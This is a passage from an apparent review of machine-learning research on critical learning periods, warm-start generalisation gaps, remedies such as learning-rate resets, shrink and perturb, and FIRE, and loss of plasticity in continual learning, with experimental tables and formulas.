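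The shared factor S − A − B explains why late deficits are harmless and early ones last. Once the two pathways together have learned the feature, this factor is zero and neither pathway changes further, so blocking one of them then has no effect. But if pathway a learns the whole feature while pathway b is blocked, the factor is already zero when the block ends, and pathway b does not learn the feature afterward.

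Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this by training networks with four layers per pathway. When they blocked pathway b for the first 150 epochs, pathway a learned every feature. A block of the same length from epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned, and a block from epoch 750 had almost no effect. They also imitated Guillery's wounded-retina experiment by permanently disabling one feature in pathway a and blocking pathway b for the first 200 epochs. Pathway b then learned only the disabled feature.

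These networks always ended up with the correct output, whichever pathway produced it. The model therefore accounts for a shift of control from one eye to the other, but not for the extra errors of a network trained on blurred images. To study errors, the researchers used matrix completion, which means filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones. The tables had 100 rows and 100 columns and a low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns (five in the final task) generated all 10,000 entries.

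A deep linear network that starts from small weights tends to fill in a table's missing entries well, because larger patterns grow quickly while smaller ones stay near zero, so it settles on a table with few patterns. Kleinman and colleagues first trained such networks on a table with ten patterns, then switched to a different table with five. With 2,000 known entries, a three-layer network recovered if the switch came early. After a long first phase, it kept the extra patterns it had built up, because many tables fit 2,000 entries. It then fitted the known entries but predicted the missing ones poorly. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the first task had no lasting effect. Training first on a table with only two patterns did no harm either.

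A single-layer network was also unaffected by the first task, but this was because it changes only the weights for the entries it sees, and so never learned to fill gaps. Its average error was 0.795 when trained from scratch, compared with 0.0001 for a three-layer network. In this setting, depth lets a network generalise but also makes it dependent on its earlier training.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods arise mainly from network depth and the structure of the data, and do not require biochemical changes. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from neural speech models, in which early exposure to a language leaves latent traces that persist after exposure ends. It argues that biologists should treat the effects of experience as the null hypothesis and show what maturation adds. For vision, the experiments that digested perineuronal nets in adult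 rats suggest that maturation adds something.

### What a higher learning rate undoes

Pawlak's challenge concerns the size of the training steps, which the linear theory treats as secondary. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. His accuracies were about one percentage point lower than the original ones, but longer blur again led to worse final results. He then reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 when the sharp images arrived and let it decline again. This nearly closed the gap between the network that began with blurred images and one trained on sharp images throughout.

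Pawlak treated warm starting in the same way. A network first trained on part of the data often ends up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. Pawlak trained a network on only 1,000 sharp images, 2% of the training set, and then on all of them. This harmed the final result more than blurring did, but resetting the learning rate closed the gap completely. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. The warm-start gap may have been easier to reverse because the small subset contained sharp images and so did not teach the network the wrong kind of filter.

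The original schedule helps explain why the reset matters. In the main experiment of Achille and colleagues, the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, including the epochs with blurred images, so after 100 epochs of blur it was about 0.0024. The blurred network then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, as many as the control, but its learning rate was about one-twentieth of the control's in each corresponding epoch.

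This seems to conflict with their finding that the critical period survives a constant learning rate. But they used a constant rate of 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value for that network and a hundredth of the value for ResNet-18. The control showed that a critical period can occur without a falling learning rate, but it did not test whether a high rate after the blur would repair the damage. Pawlak found that a higher restart value gave a better final result, and that restarting at 0.001 made the result worse when the blur ended at epoch 20 or 40. On the normal schedule, the rate would still have been about 0.054 or 0.030 at those points. In both papers, a rate of 0.001 did not repair the damage.

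In the toy loss (w² − 1)², which has valleys at −1 and +1, step size can determine whether a state is permanent. Near the bottom of a valley, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate. Below η = 0.25 the distance shrinks, and the weight stays in its valley however long training continues. Above 0.25 the weight overshoots further each time and begins to bounce from side to side. Above about 0.4 it can cross the ridge into the other valley, and above 0.5 it can diverge. If the rate then falls, the weight settles in whichever valley it occupies. A high rate in this example lets the weight leave its valley but does not determine where it settles, so in a real network the sharp images have to do that.

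The warm-start result has independent support from *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025). Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. They controlled the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. If a network's output does not change when all its weights grow by the same factor, doubling the weights cuts the effective rate of plain gradient descent to a quarter at a constant nominal rate. When they raised the learning rate for the second phase and kept the weights from growing, the final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network had started with. Raising the rate without limiting weight growth worked less well. Pawlak did not rescale the weights, but he did use weight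 decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero and may have served the same purpose.

Lyle and colleagues also found a threshold in modular arithmetic, where a small transformer had memorised answers without learning the rule. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 late in training led it to generalise, while raising it to 0.001 did not.

Lyle and colleagues ran each image experiment with five random starts, but they did not test blur. Pawlak did, in a short, single-author paper that reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. He had to reconstruct the blur from the original description, and he tested the reset only on ResNet-18, not on the network in which errors had tripled. The evidence that a higher learning rate removes the warm-start gap is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence on blur is one unreplicated study, in which a small gap remained.

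### Which corruptions do harm, and to which classes

Pawlak also tried other ways of degrading the images, keeping the original declining learning rate. At a moderate severity, changes in brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap in accuracy. Fog, motion blur and Gaussian blur reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, glass blur and heavy JPEG compression reduced it by more than two. This fits the view that lasting harm comes from losing fine spatial structure.

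Gaussian noise complicates this pattern. After 140 epochs of training on degraded images, it did more damage than pixelation or Gaussian blur at moderate severity, but less than either at the highest severity. This reversal would be expected from the original experiment with pure noise, because as noise obscures more of the photograph, the network has less to learn from it, including less that is misleading.

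In the last experiments, Pawlak degraded only the images of one, two or five of the ten classes. The network later confused the affected classes with the others. With one affected class, it wrongly assigned many images to that class. With five, it mistook affected classes for unaffected ones and vice versa. The classes whose images had always been sharp showed no extra confusion with one another. Overall accuracy can stay high in such cases, so a developer who checks only the average could miss the problem.

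Pawlak concludes that when a deficit such as blur affects only some classes, the resulting confusions between classes respond less well to a learning-rate reset than damage that affects every class. He supports this mainly with tables of which classes the network confuses, and does not compare accuracy for the same class-specific deficit with and without a reset. The confusions are plausible, because a network can use sharpness as a clue to the class if only some classes are blurred. A high learning rate might remove that shortcut or disturb what the network had learned about the unaffected classes, and his experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

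### Larger models

Networks for CIFAR-10 are tiny by current standards, and two studies from 2026 look for early critical periods in language models. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion weights. Each model spent the first half of training on English, computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half of every run, three out of four training steps used English. At all three sizes, the models that started with something other than English finished with a higher loss on English than those that started with it.

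The design makes it hard to interpret this as a critical period. A model that started with English spent 87.5% of its training steps on English, while the others spent 37.5% on English. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase long enough for learning to converge, but the largest model trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, little more than one byte per weight. The extra English could therefore account for much of the gap. Harwani and Zheng also held the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up and never reset it, so Pawlak's remedy remains untested in these models.

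The same doubt applies to their proposed remedy. Throughout both halves of training, they replaced each step, with probability 30%, with a step on English sampled from the later data. This reduced both the English loss and the average loss over English and the other text. But it also raised the share of steps spent on English from 37.5% to about 56%, so the improvement could have come from early exposure keeping the model adaptable or simply from more training on English.

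In small image networks, Harwani and Zheng found that greater width reduced the lasting harm from bad early training. They trained the networks first on images with random labels and then mostly on correctly labeled ones. Narrow networks ended up clearly worse than those that had started with correct labels, but the difference almost vanished in wide networks. The wide networks also reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first phase, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network learn with other units instead of overwriting its early training. The language models did not show this protection, perhaps because the researchers also gave larger models more data.

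Early training can also help a network later. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained language models with 135 million and 360 million weights on a short artificial task before ordinary pretraining. The models learned to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This first phase used as little as 1% of the training data. After pretraining on billions of words and word fragments and a short round of fine-tuning, the smaller model scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning than it did without the first phase. It predicted ordinary text about equally well with or without that phase.

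When the researchers moved the stack task to a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through pretraining, the gain shrank. When they put it at the end, the average gain disappeared, even at the best learning rate they tried. This comes closer to testing timing than the English experiment did, because each model received the same amount of both kinds of data. Trying several learning rates also addresses the objection that a late phase fails only because its steps are too small.

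The late phase may have failed because the model could no longer acquire the skill, or because the stack task overwrote some of its language ability and cancelled the benefit. In one controlled test, a smaller network trained on the stack task after pretraining did worse on four-step problems than one that never trained on it. Shinnick and colleagues did not resume training on ordinary text for long enough after the late phase to tell these explanations apart.

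## Why networks trained first on part of the data generalise worse

Blurred images give a network false information about photographs, so the lasting harm they do is not very surprising. Early training can also do harm when the data's only fault is that there is too little of it. Practitioners had noticed this informally before Ash and Adams (2019) studied it systematically in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*.

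Ash and Adams found that continuing to train a network on an enlarged dataset, which is called a warm start, usually produces a model that fits the training data as well as one trained from random weights but does worse on new examples. They had in mind companies that collect new data every day. A warm start seems the obvious choice for such a company because it saves computation and most of today's data are the same as yesterday's.

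### Half of the data, then all of it

Ash and Adams randomly split sets of images in half. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together. For comparison, they trained a second network from random weights on all the images. Because the split was random, the first half was a fair sample of the whole.

In one run, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each phase lasted 350 epochs. Both networks reached the highest possible accuracy on the training images, but the warm-started one did worse on unseen images, so the problem would not have shown up in the training error.

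The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of model on unseen CIFAR-10 images. The multilayer network has three fully connected layers, and logistic regression has a single layer of weights. SGD is the standard, noisy form of gradient descent, and Adam is a variant that adjusts each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradients.

| Model and training method | Half of the data only | Warm start, then all data | Fresh start on all data |
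|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Multilayer network, SGD | 37.2% | 37.4% | 39.0% |
| Multilayer network, Adam | 36.0% | 36.1% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 37.9% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

The warm-started ResNets benefited from the second half of the data, but the fresh ones gained one and a half to two times as much from it. The multilayer networks gained almost nothing after a warm start, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were slightly less accurate with all the data than with half. On photographs of house numbers, the accuracy gap between fresh and warm-started networks was 0.1 points for a ResNet trained with Adam and 7.3 points for a multilayer network trained the same way.

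Logistic regression lost less than a point on each dataset. Its loss is convex, with a single valley, so the starting point mainly affects how long training takes. A deep network can fit the same images with many settings of its weights, and the starting point influences which one it reaches. Kleinman and colleagues saw a similar contrast in experiments on filling in tables, where the first task harmed deep networks but not single-layer ones.

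Ash and Adams also found that the gap grew as the first subset's share of the data shrank. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) describes a similar experiment with subsets from 10% to 100% of the data, some with wrong labels. Every network made the same number of weight updates in the first phase, so one that started with 10% of the data went through that subset 1,000 times. Accuracy after the second phase fell consistently as the first subset became smaller and noisier.

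Shortening the first phase does not help much. Ash and Adams saved a ResNet every five epochs while it trained on half of the data, then started a second phase from each copy. Even a few epochs on that half lowered the final accuracy. The harm can also accumulate. When they added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and continued training after each addition, the network fell further behind with each batch than one they retrained from scratch every time.

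### Ordinary remedies and their price

Ash and Adams tried the usual ways of improving accuracy on unseen data, such as penalising large weights. The strongest penalty raised the warm-started ResNet's accuracy from about 50% to 63.9%, which is higher than that of a fresh start with a weak penalty. But a fresh start with the same strong penalty reached 72.7%. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* recommends such penalties for warm-started networks, which seems to conflict with this result. The explanation may be that the penalties can make a warm-started network much better without making it as good as a fresh one.

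Changing the learning rate and the number of images per step closed the gap in some cases. Ash and Adams tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and found warm-started networks that matched fresh ones. These networks took about as long to train as a fresh network, not counting the first phase. Their final weights also correlated little with their starting weights, so they had apparently forgotten most of what they learned from the first half. Pawlak's learning-rate reset closed the warm-start gap too, but he did not test whether it saved computation over a fresh start.

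### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Ash and Adams proposed a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new phase, every weight θ changes according to

θ ← λθ + p,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and p is a small random value. In practice, they took the random values from a freshly initialised network and scaled them down.

Shrinking the weights preserves most of what the network has learned. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so if its input shrinks by a factor λ, its output does too. In a network with L layers of such units and no added constants, multiplying every weight by λ therefore multiplies the final score of every class by λ^L. The class with the highest score stays the highest, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence.

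The network can learn again because it becomes less confident. In a network with three layers and two classes, the correct class might lead by 5 points on an image from the first phase, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. On a new image, it might trail by 2 points and get 11.9%. How strongly an image pushes on the weights depends on the probability missing from the correct class, which is 0.7% for the old image and 88% for the new one, so the new image pushes about 130 times as hard. Multiplying each layer's weights by λ = 0.6 shrinks the scores to 0.6³ = 0.216 of their former size. The missing probabilities become 25% and 61%, and the new image pushes only about 2.4 times as hard.

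Ash and Adams measured this imbalance in a warm-started ResNet and found that shrink and perturb largely evened it out. They suspect that the imbalance prevents the network from learning as it would from random weights. Real networks contain added constants and normalisation layers, which rescale signals, so shrinking the weights does not keep the answers exactly the same. In their experiments, only extreme shrinking reduced the ResNet's accuracy, and a multilayer network with added constants lost accuracy only when λ was below 0.6.

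When images arrived 1,000 at a time, a ResNet with λ = 0.6 and a little noise matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch and trained much faster. With smaller values of λ, the network could be more accurate than one retrained from scratch and still train faster, although training slowed as λ fell. Both the shrinking and the noise matter. With noise alone, the best accuracy was 54.4% after 165 minutes of training, while retraining from scratch reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Shrinking only the last layer did not help.

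Shrink and perturb resembles partial reprogramming, in which researchers try to make a cell younger without changing its type. One drawback of shrink and perturb is that the developer has to choose λ and the amount of noise, and the network does not learn reliably if the weights become too small. Accuracy can also drop for a while after each reset. The developer also needs the old data, since the second phase trains on old and new images together.

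### Memorisation, step size and narrow valleys

Ash and Adams showed that the gap exists but did not settle its cause. One explanation is that a network trained on few images learns to recognise them by accidental details, such as a particular patch of background. When more images arrive, the network already classifies the old ones correctly, so further training on them does little to reduce its reliance on these details. This explains why smaller and noisier subsets do more harm. It may not explain the harm from a first phase of only a few epochs, which leaves little time for memorising.

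A second explanation is that the weights grow during the first phase, which lowers the effective learning rate. In networks with normalisation layers, the output stays roughly the same when all the weights grow by a factor α. The weights then have to move α times as far to produce the same change in the output, so the slope of the loss is 1/α as steep. Plain gradient descent therefore takes steps 1/α as long on weights α times as large, and the effective rate falls by a factor of α². Adam largely cancels the size of the slope, so its effective rate falls only by a factor of α.

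In such a network, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size raises the effective learning rate about 2.8 times for plain gradient descent and 1.7 times for Adam. Part of the benefit of shrink and perturb may therefore come from larger effective steps. This fits the result of Lyle and colleagues, who closed the gap by raising the learning rate while keeping the weights from growing.

Lyle and colleagues connect this gap to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, using a fifth of the 13,689 possible pairs. Most versions got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps but could remain poor on the other pairs for a very long time. A network has to replace its initial random features in grokking, and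 features it learned from too little data after a warm start. Lyle and colleagues conjectured that the same process does both.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether small weights cause grokking or result from it. Lyle and colleagues tested this by training some networks whose weights could grow and others whose weights they regularly rescaled to a fixed size. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently, although their weights never became smaller. The others needed strong weight decay to do as well. Generalisation therefore depended on the size of the steps relative to the weights. Networks that had spent several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate also generalised once the rate rose, so the long delay had not closed a critical period.

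A high effective rate is not always enough. With normalisation layers added to the small transformer, rescaled networks failed to generalise, whatever the rate, until the researchers also applied weight decay to the layers' scaling factors. The rate must also come down again so the network can make fine adjustments. In Atari games, where a network learns by trial and error, repeatedly raising the rate sometimes made training unstable, and worked best when the increases stopped early.

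In the image experiments, Lyle and colleagues tracked how much each network's internal responses to the images changed during training. Networks whose weights had been free to grow had weight updates of similar size to those of the rescaled networks, but their responses changed much less in the second phase. Reducing only the last layer's learning rate to a tenth made no noticeable difference. Shrinking only the last layer had not helped in Ash and Adams' experiments either. These results suggest that the problem lies in the features that the earlier layers compute.

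The third explanation is that the first phase may leave the network in a narrow, steep-sided valley of the loss landscape, where solutions are often thought to generalise less well. Small steps cannot leave such a valley, but steps too large for its curvature can, as in the toy loss (w² − 1)².

These explanations are compatible. Memorisation could explain why the early features are poor, and a low effective learning rate could explain why later training leaves them in place. A narrow valley may be the same situation described in terms of the loss landscape. The effective learning rate has the strongest evidence, because Lyle and colleagues changed it directly and the gap closed. Their result does not rule out memorisation, since larger steps could also overwrite memorised details.

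### How much depends on the training recipe

Ash and Adams did not use data augmentation in these experiments, though most developers of image models do. Augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping or flipping them. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports extensive experiments with standard training recipes, including augmentation, in which a warm start did not reduce accuracy on unseen data. This held for training from scratch, fine-tuning pretrained models and training foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

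If this holds up, the warm-start gap results partly from unusually bare training setups. The finding also supports the memorisation account, because a network that is never trained on exactly the same image twice has less opportunity to learn accidental details.

*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) found similar results for repeated resets. Methods such as shrink and perturb added little or nothing to accuracy when the developer had carefully tuned the other techniques against memorisation, though they made accuracy less sensitive to the choice of learning rate and weight decay. When some of the training labels were wrong, resets improved the results significantly even with careful tuning.

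### DASH and FIRE

Shrink and perturb shrinks every weight by the same factor, and later methods try to be more selective. In 2024 Baekrok Shin and colleagues introduced DASH, short for direction-aware shrinking. It compares the direction of the weights with the gradient of the loss, and shrinks weights that appear to encode memorised noise more than those that encode useful features.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, treat the reset as a problem of finding the nearest suitable weights. A layer's weight matrix W stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and training tends to make these factors uneven. Han and colleagues measure the unevenness as ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when the matrix stretches every direction by exactly 1. Good random starting weights are close to this condition. The nearest matrix that meets it is

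W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

which keeps the directions and sets every stretching factor to 1. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, its unevenness is about 65. The reset brings both factors to 1 and the unevenness to 0. FIRE then multiplies the matrix by a constant to restore a suitable overall scale.

Computing the formula exactly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE approximates it. It first divides the whole matrix by its overall size, then repeatedly replaces each stretching factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. In the example, the smaller factor starts at about 0.03 and reaches 0.25 after five repetitions and 0.98 after ten. Han and colleagues used ten repetitions for their warm-start tests on images and five for a language model.

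In those image tests, each network trained on 10% of the data for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it for 100. FIRE gave the best accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with a larger convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet. With a small transformer on CIFAR-100, DASH did better than FIRE, while shrink and perturb did about as well as FIRE. Han and colleagues ran each experiment with three random starts and used no data augmentation, so the tests do not show how much FIRE would help with a standard training recipe.

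Resetting the Tiny ImageNet network once took 0.002 seconds with shrink and perturb, 0.06 seconds with FIRE and 69 seconds with DASH. DASH also needed about 2.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 55 megabytes for FIRE.

Han and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss on the incoming data right after each reset. FIRE left a smoother loss landscape than shrink and perturb. DASH smoothed the landscape especially well, but it also moved the weights furthest from their trained values, and its accuracy dropped sharply after resets when data arrived in stages. A smooth landscape is therefore not enough if the reset also destroys useful features.

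### Why pretraining usually helps

Starting from partly trained weights can do harm, yet developers routinely start from pretrained ones. Warm starting and fine-tuning differ mainly in what a network could learn from the second dataset alone. In a warm start, the second dataset contains all of the first, so the first phase can save time but cannot add information. Fine-tuning normally uses far less data than pretraining did, and the pretraining corpus contains much that the fine-tuning data lack. A fresh network trained only on the fine-tuning data would have to learn language from a small sample.

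Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on one image dataset and then on varying amounts of another. With little data from the second dataset, the pretrained network usually did better than a fresh one, but there was often a point beyond which the fresh network did better. When the two datasets were very different, the fresh network sometimes did better at every size. They could not predict the crossover point, but shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better network on either side of it.

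The breadth of the first dataset probably matters as well. A network trained on only a few thousand images can fit them using accidental details, but such details help little in predicting a very large and varied body of text. Features that help across such a corpus are more likely to be useful for the next task, so the developer has less reason to overwrite them.

The training budget can also affect whether a fresh start works better than a warm start. Han and colleagues trained a language model of about 100 million weights on text from Wikipedia and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web pages. This was a warm start, since the second dataset included the first, but a model reset to random weights did worse than one that continued training. Ash and Adams had trained their fresh networks until they stopped improving, whereas the reset model had only the second phase to relearn what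 the reset had erased. FIRE did better than either resetting or continuing, without tuning. The language model was tiny by current standards, and Han and colleagues did not test FIRE on fine-tuning.

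## Loss of plasticity when tasks keep changing

A warm start involves one change in the data. In continual learning, the data keep changing, as when a robot moves from house to house or a company updates the same model for years. Researchers have found that a network trained this way can learn each new task a little worse than the last, until its hidden layers barely improve its performance.

### Three ways to fail on changing data

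A network that moves on to a new task can fail in three ways. It can forget the old task, fail to fit the new training examples, or fit them but do badly on unseen ones. The last two are both losses of plasticity, while forgetting is a separate problem.

Forgetting, failure to fit and poor generalisation need separate measurements. Retesting a network on the old task detects forgetting. A network is failing to fit if a fresh network reaches a lower training error in the same number of steps. It generalises poorly if it is less accurate on unseen examples than another network that fits its training data equally well. The warm-started ResNets still reached perfect training accuracy but had lost some ability to generalise.

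Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur separately. Moving the toy weight from 3 to −1 caused complete forgetting of the first objective but no difficulty in learning the second. A remedy for one failure can also worsen the other. For example, penalising movement away from the old weights reduces forgetting but can make the new task harder to learn.

### Two thousand pairs of photographs

The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paired 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained a convolutional network for 250 passes through 1,200 small images and tested it on 200 unseen ones. They reset only the last layer between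 tasks. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a lasting decline in accuracy had to come from the network.

The network classified up to 88% of unseen images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and scores each class directly from the pixels. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a fall from 89% to 77% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. The network did better on the first two tasks with a learning rate of 0.01 than with smaller rates, but it ended below the linear network. With smaller rates, it improved for a while, then declined to slightly above the linear network. These results are averages over 30 runs, and one member of the team reproduced them independently.

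A second experiment used the techniques that had helped with warm starts. An 18-layer ResNet began with five classes from CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time, keeping the images of the old ones. The researchers used data augmentation and weight decay, and reset the learning rate to 0.1 at each addition. Up to 40 classes, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was about 5% lower. Resetting the learning rate can therefore close the gap after one change of data without preventing a decline over repeated changes.

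The researchers also trained networks of different sizes on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a new way for each task. Networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 lost some.

### A robot that stops learning to walk

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards, and its own behaviour determines what data it sees. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards using PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human preferences. Every two million steps, they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

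Training also failed when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Such experiments usually stop at around three million steps, so most would end before the collapse. Forgetting and loss of plasticity both contributed, since the network lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

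### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating the slopes that gradient descent follows. Dohare and colleagues propose a variant, continual backpropagation, that also replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. After each ordinary update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score u for each unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's current output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer gives it little weight.
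2. It sets aside units that are too young, meaning those that have had fewer than a fixed number of updates (1,000 in the CIFAR-100 experiment) since their last reset.
3. It adds a small fraction of the number of remaining units to a running count. When the count exceeds 1, it picks the unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the count.
4. It gives this unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and returns its score and age to zero.

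Because its outgoing weights start at zero, the new unit does not disturb the network's output. Those zero weights would also give it the lowest possible score, so young units need protection from being replaced. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, which had 512 units, the replacement rate was 0.00001 per update, so the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

On the pairs of photographs, this method did better than all the others the team tested and showed no decline over 5,000 tasks. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a network trained with it matched one retrained from scratch. The simulated robot kept improving when the researchers combined the method with a mild penalty on large weights. They used the method from the first task in every experiment, so the results show that it prevents loss of plasticity, but not how well it would restore plasticity in a network that had already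 lost it.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a random component to sustain learning, but their own results suggest that randomness helps in many settings without being necessary in all of them. An ordinary penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 pairs of photographs. On the shuffled digits, however, the penalty only slowed the decline, and in the robot experiments it worked only when it was so strong that the robot got stuck with a mediocre way of walking.

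### Proposed causes

Inactive units are the simplest explanation. If a ReLU unit's total input is negative for every example, its output is always zero. The gradients for its incoming weights are then also zero, so gradient descent cannot change them. In the shuffled-digit test, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks. Pixel values there are never negative, and Dohare and colleagues note that a unit that dies in the first layer stays dead forever. They write that standard networks "gradually and irreversibly lose their diversity". For these units, the loss is irreversible under gradient descent alone, but a reset can make them active again.

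Weight growth is another possible cause of the loss of plasticity. In the same experiment, the average weight size rose steadily, and larger weights lower the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers. But when a penalty stopped this growth, the share of dead units still rose and plasticity still declined.

A third explanation is that units become redundant. The effective rank measures how many distinct signals a layer provides. If the singular values of the matrix of its outputs, each divided by their sum, are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective rank is

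exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

Four equally strong signals give an effective rank of 4. If one signal makes up 97% of the total strength and the other three 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A few signals may be enough for the finished task but leave little to build on for the next task. In the experiments, the effective rank fell as plasticity fell.

The fourth explanation is that training gradually flattens the loss landscape in most directions, leaving high curvature in only a few. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Alex Lewandowski and colleagues. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + 0.01b²). Gradient descent diverges along the steep direction a if the learning rate exceeds 0.02. At that rate, b shrinks by only 0.02% per step and takes about 5,000 steps to fall to a third of its value. A network in such a region may still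 have much to learn but be unable to learn it quickly.

The last candidate cause is the running averages that the optimiser stores alongside the weights. Adam moves each weight by η·m/√v, where m is a running average of its slope and v a running average of the squared slope. By default, each step keeps 90% of the old m and 99.9% of the old v, so v adapts far more slowly. If a slope has long been close to zero and a new task raises it to a constant 1, then after ten steps m is 0.65 but √v is only 0.10, and the weight moves about 6.5 times as far per step as it will once both averages settle. If both averages keep 99%, m/√v never exceeds 1 in this example. When Dohare and colleagues made this change for the robot, the failure became less severe but did not disappear. Averages left over from earlier tasks can also point in the wrong direction, as *SingularClip* (2026) notes. But the digit networks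 also lost plasticity under plain gradient descent, which keeps no such averages, so Adam's averages cannot be the whole cause.

### Where the explanations disagree

Each explanation has exceptions. Shrink and perturb almost eliminated the decline on shuffled digits even though it left a lower effective rank than ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse, yet the three measures that Dohare and colleagues tracked (dead units, weight size and rank) were about the same as in ordinary training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found growing numbers of inactive units in two small language models but not in a still smaller one that also lost plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that on a sequence of ImageNet tasks, effective rank put the training methods in the right order,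 while weight size mainly reflected the type of network.

Wang and colleagues proved that a good score on some of these measures does not guarantee that a network can learn a new task. Their network has one hidden layer, and its output weights are zero. Suppose it is trained on 100 inputs, and the new task is to output 1 for one of them, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. If the hidden layer responds identically to the two special inputs, their contributions to the gradient of the output weights cancel exactly. The hidden weights cannot change either, because no gradient passes back through output weights of zero. The network therefore never learns, whatever the learning rate, although the effective rank of its hidden layer can be 98 out of a possible 100. A wide enough network with random hidden weights would very probably remove nearly all of the error in one step. The example is artificial,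 as they acknowledge, but it shows that a network's ability to learn depends both on how it represents its inputs, which rank describes, and on which inputs the new labels require it to tell apart.

They then tested the measures on real training runs. They saved copies of small networks during continual learning and measured how much 100 steps on a new task reduced each copy's loss, as a fraction of its starting value. The table shows how often each measure ranked two copies correctly; guessing would be right half the time. In the regression task, the network predicts a number from a list of ones and zeros, a few of which change slowly.

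| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |
| Effective rank of the last hidden layer | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the curvature matrix | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Optimisation readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |

On the shuffled digits, copies with more active units tended to learn less. Optimisation readiness is the measure that Wang and colleagues propose,

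(‖g‖²/L) · ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V),

where g is the slope of the loss on the new task, L is the loss and V is how much the slope varies between small batches of data. It is high when the slope is large for the remaining error and consistent across batches. It predicts well because it measures the slope that drives the next step, but for the same reason it does not explain why the slope became small or noisy. The tests covered only small networks with ReLU units.

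The causes are also hard to separate because they are linked. Han and colleagues proved that when a layer's weight matrix stretches all directions almost equally, this limits the curvature of the loss, keeps the effective rank high and prevents any unit from being much less active than the others. The proofs rely on simplified inputs, but they suggest how a single change in the weights could affect several measures at once and how a remedy aimed at one could improve the rest.

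### Does abrupt change exaggerate the problem?

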